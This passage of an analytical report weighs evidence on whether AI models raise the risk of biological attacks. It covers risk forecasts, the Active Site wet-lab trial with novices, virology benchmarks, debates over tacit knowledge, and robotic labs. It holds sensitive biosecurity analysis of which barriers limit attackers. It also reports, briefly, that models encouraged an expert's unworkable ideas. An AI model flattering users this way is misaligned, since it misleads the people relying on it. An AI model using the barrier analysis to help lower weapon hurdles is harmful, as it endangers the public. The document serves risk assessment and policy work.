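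Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and supplied their own numbers. The group's median estimates of the annual risk were 0.1 per cent today and 0.6 per cent with advanced AI help, with 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths respectively. The experts' medians alone were 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. Some reviewers' 90 per cent ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew at each step of the model, with the median range covering about one order of magnitude for the number of people, two for the risk of an epidemic and three for deaths.

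The reviewers' rough agreement with Righetti is only weak support for his estimates. They had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. FRI recommended the superforecasters because of their answers to its 2025 survey, which Righetti had used to set several parameters. The FRI and GovAI figures therefore share some of the same judgements, and their closeness should not be treated as agreement between two independent findings.

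### Forecasts tested against a laboratory trial

FRI's next survey asked for forecasts that could be checked against a controlled trial, which a non-profit called Active Site was running to test whether AI models helped novices with wet-lab tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results, then surveyed them again once they knew the results.

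In the trial, 6.6 per cent of the novices with only the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who also had AI models, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 12 and 27 per cent respectively. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups of forecasters were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, though the ranking held in more than three-quarters of resampled versions of the data.

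The 2025 panel underestimated how soon models would do well on a written virology test, while this one overestimated how much models would help people in the lab. Together, these errors suggest that expert intuition is unreliable about how a model's test score relates to its practical use, and any estimate of AI-assisted attacks depends on that relationship.

FRI also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. This time the event included accidental releases and covered any outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter said 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold gap. By then o3 had met the condition that the 2025 experts had linked to 1.5 per cent. This was a different group, but its median does not suggest that forecasters had moved to the higher figure,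 even though the event was defined more broadly.

Sixty-five of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent. Such a small change makes sense if much of the risk forecasters had in mind comes from laboratory accidents, states or trained biologists, none of which the trial tested. Estimates also moved closer together, but Parry and colleagues had shown forecasters each other's estimates as well as the results, so some of that may be conformity.

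The forecasters then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25 per cent of the novices with AI succeeded, against 5 per cent of those without, their median estimate of annual risk rose to 0.7 per cent. If half succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.25 per cent that the 2025 panel gave for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

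A fivefold rise in novices' success thus roughly doubled the forecast risk, whereas Righetti's estimate rose sevenfold in his scenario. The amounts of added risk differ less than these ratios. Parry and colleagues found an increase of 0.4 percentage points, Righetti's reviewers added 0.5 and Righetti added 0.9. FRI's total includes accidents and attacks by states, which helping novices would barely affect, so the same added risk produces a smaller ratio.

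### The one-in-five figure

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) reported a 21 per cent chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions". If the risk is the same each year, that is about 4.6 per cent a year, three times FRI's highest median.

The underlying survey is reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project of the MIT FutureTech research group. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts in 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For "weapons and cyberattacks", a category broader than biological misuse, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21.0 per cent if companies and governments added no further precautions, and 12 per cent if they took cost-effective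 ones.

That category combines malicious software, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. A wave of cyberattacks costing more than $100 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. The published figure does not separate out the biological share, so it cannot serve as an upper limit or a midpoint for biological misuse.

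The method also pushes the number up. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while FRI reports medians. Participants rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than others and less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They describe the results as a summary of expert beliefs and warn against treating them as real-world frequencies.

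### Are these numbers more than guesses?

A sceptic can fairly call all of these figures guesses stated with unjustified precision. Nobody can check a 0.3 per cent annual risk against experience within a useful time. Righetti himself notes that Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. A figure such as 1.05 per cent can also give readers false confidence if they see it without its interval of 0.15 to 12.75 per cent.

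Righetti defends his approach by arguing that a simple model shows where people disagree and lets them substitute their own assumptions. Readers can see, for example, that the assumed doubling in willingness to attack adds about 0.4 percentage points to his result, and that biologists account for most of the risk today in his model. They couldn't examine a bare statement that the danger is "serious" in the same way. Some of the model's assumptions can also be tested, although its overall estimate cannot. The Active Site trial showed that people's expectations of novices in the laboratory were too high, and many revised their forecasts as a result.

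The defence justifies the structure of these estimates better than their totals. Righetti grades the evidence as good for the number of people and the death toll, but poor for laboratory success, willingness to try and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. Stating these poorly supported assumptions clearly does not make them more reliable. The estimates are good enough to show which assumptions matter most and to compare scenarios, but not to distinguish an annual risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

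### The figures over ten years

None of the forecasters gave a ten-year risk. The last column of the table compounds each annual figure over ten years, as if the risk were known and constant. FRI's questions concerned 2028 alone, and extending the answers to a decade is a step that its participants did not take. (The 1.05 and 12.75 per cent are the more exact forms of Righetti's 1.0 and 13.)

Accounting for uncertainty in the annual rate can raise the ten-year risk. The table's figure of 10.0 per cent assumes Righetti's estimate of 1.05 per cent a year. If his uncertainty about that estimate is roughly lognormal, with a spread that matches his interval, averaging the ten-year risk over the whole distribution gives about 17 per cent.

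| Estimate | What it counts | Annual risk | Ten-year equivalent if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, today | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, caused by one to five attackers | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Deliberate or accidental outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, baseline | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 3.0% |
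| Righetti's reviewers, advanced AI help | As for Righetti | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| Parry and colleagues, if 25% of novices with AI succeed | As after the trial | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Righetti, advanced AI help | As for Righetti today | 1.05% | 10.0% |
| Parry and colleagues, if 50% of novices with AI succeed | As after the trial | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, if AI matches top virologists on the test | As for the baseline | 1.5% | 14.0% |
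| Righetti, advanced AI help, top of the 90% interval | As for Righetti today | 12.75% | 74% |

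## How much do AI models help people with biological work?

The higher figures in that table are based on the assumption that AI models help people a great deal with biological work. Researchers have tested this both on computers, using written questions and programming tasks, and in a wet lab. The results differ widely. Novices using models from mid-2025 answered more than three times as many biology questions correctly as novices with only the internet. In the Active Site trial, models of the same generation produced no such gain in the laboratory.

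### The Virology Capabilities Test

The most prominent written test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions test whether someone can find and fix what went wrong in a virology experiment, a skill virologists normally learn in the lab. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026), about three dozen leading experts, who each answered part of the test, averaged 22 per cent. The newest models at the time scored between 55 and 61 per cent without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

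The marking partly explains why experts score so low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Random guessing succeeds about one time in sixteen with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. Their score of 22 per cent therefore doesn't show how often virologists correctly diagnose problems in their own laboratories.

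Models and virologists answered the same questions and were marked the same way. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94 per cent of the virologists, even in their own specialities. But a high score shows only that a model can solve a problem an expert has already described in technical terms. A novice whose experiment fails must first notice the failure, work out which details matter and describe them to the model.

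### Novices with models at a computer

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices to test how much of a model's ability people gain by using it. Ten, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, took written tests over two months. They alternated between problems where they could use AI models and problems where they had only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Most did one long computing task, either with or without models. Those with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

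Across all the tasks, models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while experts averaged 22.2 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3 per cent with models and 10.4 per cent without, while experts scored 31.0 per cent. Experts outscored novices with models on a test of general molecular biology, by 32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent.

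Zhang and colleagues say that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate overall. They label the interval around that figure (2.63 to 6.87) as an odds-ratio interval, so 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At 5 per cent accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053, and at 17 per cent they are 17 to 83, or 0.205. The second figure is 3.9 times the first, and the unrounded accuracies could easily give 4.16.

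Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high (17 divided by 5). Multiplying a probability of success by the odds ratio of 4.16 would overstate the gain by about a fifth, and the error would be far larger if success were more common. For example, a rise from 50 to 80 per cent has an odds ratio of 4 but makes success only 1.6 times as likely.

The gain on written tests is too large to dismiss, but it comes from ten people. Some of them may have had practice in evaluating language models, since Zhang and colleagues say that some participants did, without saying which. The comparison with experts also favours the novices, who could spend up to an hour and a half on a virology question, at least three times as long as the experts had.

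Novices often did worse with a model than the model did by itself. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 on its own, almost twice the average for novices with models. Novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 per cent of the time with models and about 35 per cent without. Safeguards do not seem to have hindered participants with models much, since about 90 per cent of them gave no sign in their notes of struggling with the safeguards.

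Models gave no measurable benefit on one long virology task, where novices scored 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that the task relied on, and they suspect this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right source. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from searching and summarising, and somebody who already had the right documents would gain less. This explanation is tentative because the task had other problems, including a missing section in the instructions.

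### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Active Site's wet-lab trial, the first large trial of its kind. Earlier studies with human participants, including RAND's and OpenAI's in 2024, mostly dealt with planning and finding information. The few that involved laboratory work were small or short.

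Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and largely overlapped with those in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, so those filters cannot explain a weak result. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

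Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours). They worked alone on five tasks without instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Three of the tasks (growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a virus) made up the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, Active Site used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried a single project from start to finish.

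Only nine people achieved the main outcome, completing all three core tasks: four with models and five without.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
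| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though the interval for every task includes 1, which would mean no effect. The clearest sign of help was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent with models succeeded and 62.5 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple tests, and four independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive nearly one time in five.

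The improvement in growing cells was about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the 12 points that Zhang and colleagues found across their computer tasks. The ratio was far smaller (1.25 compared with about 3.4) because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells. Computer and laboratory results do differ for the harder tasks, but part of the contrast comes from comparing ratios with very different baseline success rates.

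### What so few successes can show

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar results.

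The trial found no sign that moderate help at every stage of an attack multiplies into a large overall gain, though in principle it could. The same statistical model estimated a gain of 1.3 times for the core tasks, slightly less than for a single typical task, and the observed completion rate was lower with AI models than without them. With only nine completions in total, a multiplying effect would be hard to detect.

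Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 steps, all but the last step of joining DNA. For each task, they estimated a probability between 81 and 96 per cent that having a model helped people get further. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate successes would be, because someone who starts a task early and stays ahead is counted again at every later step. Still, they suggest that models helped people start and make progress, even if few finished. With more than eight weeks, that progress might eventually lead to success.

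Active Site designed the trial to detect a rise in the success rate on the core tasks from about 19 to 40 per cent. Success rates turned out so low that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no difference.

The trial is more informative about gains in percentage points. The interval for the main outcome runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. That excludes both the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected and the ten-point gain that Righetti's higher estimates assume, though the task, participants and time allowed all differed somewhat. It does not exclude a doubling of the success rate, because doubling 6.6 per cent adds only 6.6 points. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly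 concludes, with some confidence, that there was no large effect, and reports signs of modest help.

The ratio of success rates matters for the annual risk because it is the factor by which to multiply the success rate of people who attempt an attack. Doubling even a low success rate would double the risk from that group. A gain of less than seven percentage points sounds reassuring only because most novices fail with or without a model.

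The trial's conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they could work only during sessions, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. In Righetti's estimates, most of the science graduates who succeed persist for at least a year, and an eight-week trial cannot show how much a model would help them.

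### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The gap between written tests and laboratory results could mean that novices understood what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any individual model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

But many participants never had a correct plan to carry out. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of how people in the group with models tried to join pieces of DNA. Participants must first choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which takes no manual skill. According to the original records, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so based on those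 records, most appeared to have failed at the laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what participants had used. Many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 of the 60 used the right pieces, and four of those used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

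Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31, or about two-thirds, had a plan that could not have worked. The other 17 had a workable plan. Among all the people with a workable plan, 41 per cent succeeded, twice the 21 per cent implied by the original records. If all 60 had begun with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32 per cent of the whole group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose the right plan are likely to be better in the laboratory as well.

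The models' mistakes were part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that they often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but requested the right materials at a similar rate. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the mid-2025 models did poorly on badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask.

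The reanalysis does not show that models gave worse advice than the internet did, because these counts cover only the group with models. People in the other group may have made the same mistakes just as often, and 14 of them completed the task. What the counts do show is that failures of planning and failures of manual skill both mattered. A better model could correct a bad plan, even if it could do little for clumsy hands. (How much of the remaining difficulty is tacit knowledge is a separate dispute.)

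Using a model more did not help people spot its errors. On the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to compare, heavier use was not reliably linked to success. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a person who needs a model's help is poorly placed to recognise bad advice.

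### Newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. They suggest that a new trial might therefore find more uplift, which is reasonable given how many people had failed at the planning stage. But finding that the advice has improved does not show how many novices would follow it, or what they would manage to do with it in a laboratory.

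The newest models still have difficulty choosing well between experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents had to choose the next experiment, given everything the scientists had known at the time. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5 per cent. The agents were good at interpreting earlier results but rarely chose the right next step. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

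That study also has weaknesses, because it is a company's preprint with only 20 tasks and treats the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, when another choice might have worked as well. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older tests, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. Like the Virology Capabilities Test, these tasks measure what a model can do with a problem that somebody else has prepared.

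No one appears to have published results from a wet-lab trial of 2026 models yet. Active Site scheduled a follow-up to its first trial for later in 2026. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million and says a large trial took a team of four more than a year. The main obstacle is therefore time and staff more than money. Hindustan Times counted four new leading models with better biological capabilities in the six months Active Site took to publish its results. If new models keep coming out at that rate, the models tested in each trial will already be out of date when the results appear.

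### Help for novices and help for biologists

Righetti's risk model can be used to turn these results into rough estimates of annual risk. On his central values, people without a doctorate in biology account for about a quarter of today's annual risk of 0.15 per cent. If AI models made their laboratory success 1.4 times as likely and changed nothing else, the annual risk would rise to about 0.17 per cent. At 2.6 times, the top of the trial's interval, it would be about 0.21 per cent. Over ten years, the cumulative risk would be 1.7 or 2.1 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent without the extra help. The calculation assumes that the gain on a typical task in the trial applies to a whole laboratory project, which nobody has tested.

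Helping biologists could increase the risk more. Righetti assumes that advanced AI help would double the laboratory success of people with a doctorate. If models did that and helped no one else, the annual risk would rise to about 0.27 per cent. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced degree in biology might be more likely to benefit from models. They already have the manual skill, and they are more likely to notice bad advice.

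The evidence on experts comes largely from AI developers. Hindustan Times reports that, in Anthropic's tests, PhD biologists who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those with only the internet. Yet every protocol contained at least one error that would have made the experiment fail. In another test, Anthropic asked biology experts to use Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological agent, and human judges found flaws in even the best plans. The company's evaluators also found that its models often encouraged an expert's unworkable idea instead of suggesting an alternative.

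Anthropic reported these results from tests of its own products, and they concern written plans. A critical error in a plan may matter less than it seems, because a trained biologist can often find a fault when an experiment fails and try again. The number of plans with errors is therefore weak evidence of how many would still have errors after a month of laboratory work.

Developers' safety decisions are not direct evidence of uplift. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That is a sensible reason for caution, but a forecaster cannot infer from it whether success has become 1.1 times or five times as likely.

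Experiments could narrow that range for trained biologists, as the Active Site trial did for novices. Torres says the field still lacks good data on whether models make the most difference for people with wet-lab experience or people who are especially skilled at using AI. Researchers cannot test the most dangerous work directly, since building parts of a weapon to measure uplift would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention. A trial with trained biologists and a harmless virus would avoid that problem and test the group that, in Righetti's model, contributes most to today's risk.

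## Is hands-on laboratory skill still the main barrier?

Righetti's model gives a rough idea of how much the difficulty of laboratory work reduces the risk. With his central values for today, the annual risk is 0.15 per cent. It would be about 13 per cent if everyone in the model could make a virus, while the other obstacles and people's willingness to attack stayed the same. Nobody expects AI to turn everyone who can afford the equipment into a competent virologist, but the comparison shows that laboratory work is by far the largest obstacle in his estimate, apart from the rarity of people who want to attack. How long it stays that way depends on why laboratory work is difficult, which experts disagree about.

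Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks most assessments of AI and biological weapons overrate written information. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a protocol always leaves out part of what its authors know. Individuals build up skill over years of practice and may not be aware of all of it. A team knows more than its members do separately, and that shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits also affect how well people learn from one another.

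Even a complete protocol needs changes when used in a new laboratory, because the water, equipment, supplies and staff are different. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions biologists who can tell that their cells look healthy but cannot explain why. She also says that skill with one biological agent helps little with another, so even an expert who changes agents has a lot to relearn.

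### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union had trouble transferring hands-on skill within its own weapons programme. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts the total time at five years. Another plant, which received documents and samples for a smallpox weapon, also needed the weapon's designers on site.

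Strong scientists had to learn weapons work almost from scratch. Vector, a Soviet centre founded in the 1970s, had a famous smallpox expert as its director and recruited leading virologists. According to Hear This Idea, its staff still took about five years to acquire the necessary expertise, with training from another weapons institute. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

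These histories are good evidence that documents alone can leave capable people stuck for years. They are weaker evidence about a lone attacker, because both governments wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and deliver, and somebody trying to start an epidemic would not need all of that. The delay at Stepnogorsk also had more than one cause. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but the three years of adaptation were largely trial and error, and an AI model good at choosing experiments might have shortened them.

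A barrier that specialists overcome in five years, half of the decade in question, mainly protects against people who give up sooner. Under Righetti's assumptions about how long people persist, most people would probably give up before then.

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work on biological agents, yet its biological attacks caused no known deaths. One proposed explanation is that its lead biologist, who had trained in virology, misunderstood a basic fact about the bacterium he was working with. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that expertise does not carry over from one agent to another. But such a mistake would be a gap in factual rather than tacit knowledge, and a textbook or chatbot could have corrected it if he had thought to ask.

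Secrecy made it harder for Aum to organise its work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says covert programmes usually manage people in ways that hinder learning, because they have to avoid detection. She cites Aum, Iraq and the Soviet Union as evidence that the mere threat of an inspection or police visit can make a programme stop work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy its stocks. Better technical advice would not have prevented such interruptions. Aum is therefore clearer evidence for her view of organisations than for her view of manual skill.

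### The argument that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. Their main example is a self-taught Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use his case, and earlier efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, to identify elements of a successful technical project that a language model can put into words. They reason that a motivated person with access to those explanations may not need a mentor.

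The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry alone, but not how often this happens. People know about him because he succeeded, while many who gave up or made useless products remain unknown. He also worked with chemicals, whereas living organisms are less predictable and more sensitive to handling, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards as the special difficulty of biological weapons.

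Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for making a live virus, and conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. That conclusion goes further than the conversations can support, because Brent is a molecular biologist who knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models often gave wrong advice in the Active Site trial, where novices asked the questions. The two results are compatible if the quality of a model's advice depends on the quality of the question.

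SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a narrower argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that people use “tacit knowledge” to mean any know-how an experiment requires. They and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, claim that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, and they warn biosecurity professionals against relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

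If they are right, the barrier consists of foundational skills that universities teach to large numbers of students, and a patient person could learn them without having worked on weapons before. But these skills are still slow and difficult to learn. Most participants in the Active Site trial were undergraduates, and very few completed the core tasks.

Experienced scientists may also be poor judges of how easy their work is for others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that she once asked a former weapons scientist in Russia whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He immediately said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he kept thinking of more expertise they would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists also changed their minds when they did this. Virologists also made the least accurate forecasts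 of the Active Site trial's results.

### What would settle the disagreement?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that her critics define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that people can write down. She accepts that scientists can put some of it into words when they work side by side. But step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting help are still written information, which cannot train a person's hands or eyes. A novice cannot judge whether the advice is right, and even experts, who can judge it better, have to test it at the bench. Correct advice may also need adapting to the laboratory.

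Her reply is strongest for large programmes, where many people have to coordinate their work. But she goes too far in claiming that replicating past work requires every form of tacit knowledge, including a team's shared knowledge. Scientists do reproduce published results without bringing in the original team, though it often takes them several tries. The two sides also disagree partly because they are discussing different projects. She considers the whole development of a weapon, including scaling up, testing and dissemination, while SecureBio's scientists have the simplest harmful project in mind.

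Researchers could test the disagreement about novices by giving two groups of them the same harmless laboratory project and the same expert-checked instructions. Only one group would have a mentor in the room. If verbal guidance is nearly sufficient, as Brent and McKelvey suggest, the mentor should make little difference. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, the group with a mentor should do much better.

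In the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, about two-fifths of the novices who had a workable plan for joining pieces of DNA succeeded without a mentor. This suggests that hands-on skill may still be a significant barrier, though some novices can overcome it.

Studies of trained biologists would also help. Researchers could each complete a project with a harmless organism they had not worked with before, some with an AI model and some without. If the model cut the learning time from a year to a few weeks, expertise with one agent would transfer more easily than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes. Her account would be more plausible if both groups still needed months of practice. Repeating the project in another laboratory could show how much of the delay came from local conditions.

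### Can models acquire a scientist's judgement?

Even if laboratory skill is the main barrier today, that barrier may weaken within ten years. Part of that skill is the judgement to notice what went wrong and decide what to try next. In LabBench, Reilly and colleagues at Gamow Labs tested AI agents on real laboratory decisions, and the best agent met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents met 47 per cent of the criteria for identifying something, but only 21 per cent of those for choosing, committing or ranking. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. In one drug study, four of the five agents designed the right experiment but ranked it second.

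Reilly and colleagues took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added a sentence directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. It then got all five right, though it had only one attempt at each. For now, this supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, since experience teaches a scientist where to look. Over ten years it is less reassuring, because teaching a model to use what it already knows may be easier than supplying knowledge that it lacks. (Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks for customers, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap that more data could close.)

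Reading raw results is a more basic skill. OpenAI measures it with BioBasicsBench, its set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, tested models on 750 tasks that experts wrote to resemble real research. The best model passed 36.1 per cent.

Scores can rise quickly. On the 99 medicinal chemistry problems in OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2 per cent of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3 per cent and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra again did worse at choosing compounds than at explaining evidence. OpenAI built these problems from published papers and patents, some of which the models may have seen in training, while LabBench uses private records. This may explain part of the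 difference in scores between the two tests, although the marking also differs. An attacker's failed experiment would be closer to the problems in LabBench, because nobody would have published the explanation.

### Can robots replace skilled hands?

To test how far a model could direct real experiments, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to produce a harmless test protein more cheaply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes six rounds in which GPT-5 designed experiments, robots ran them and the results went back to the model. In six months, the system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. The protein's cost fell to $422 per gram, 40 per cent below the previous best of $698.

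*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem, set the limits within which GPT-5 could work, and prepared and loaded the materials. GPT-5 planned the details, while a separate program restricted it to experiments that the robots could physically perform. Of the 480 plates (trays holding many small reactions) that GPT-5 designed, the team found fundamental flaws in only two after running them.

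GPT-5 made a real scientific contribution. Before it had internet access, it suggested a cheaper substitute for one ingredient, a change that had also been central to the previous record. But the largest improvement came after the team gave it internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing that record. The team also improved two of the biological materials at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the model. Michael Jewett, who led the group behind the earlier record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own.

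The project shows that a robot can replace skilled manual work in a narrow, repetitive task. It is weaker evidence about work with living organisms, because the reactions used material extracted from cells rather than growing cells. The robots could also repeat the work thousands of times. Ginkgo already had a working laboratory and staff who knew how to prepare the materials, so much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls tacit knowledge was in place before GPT-5 designed anything.

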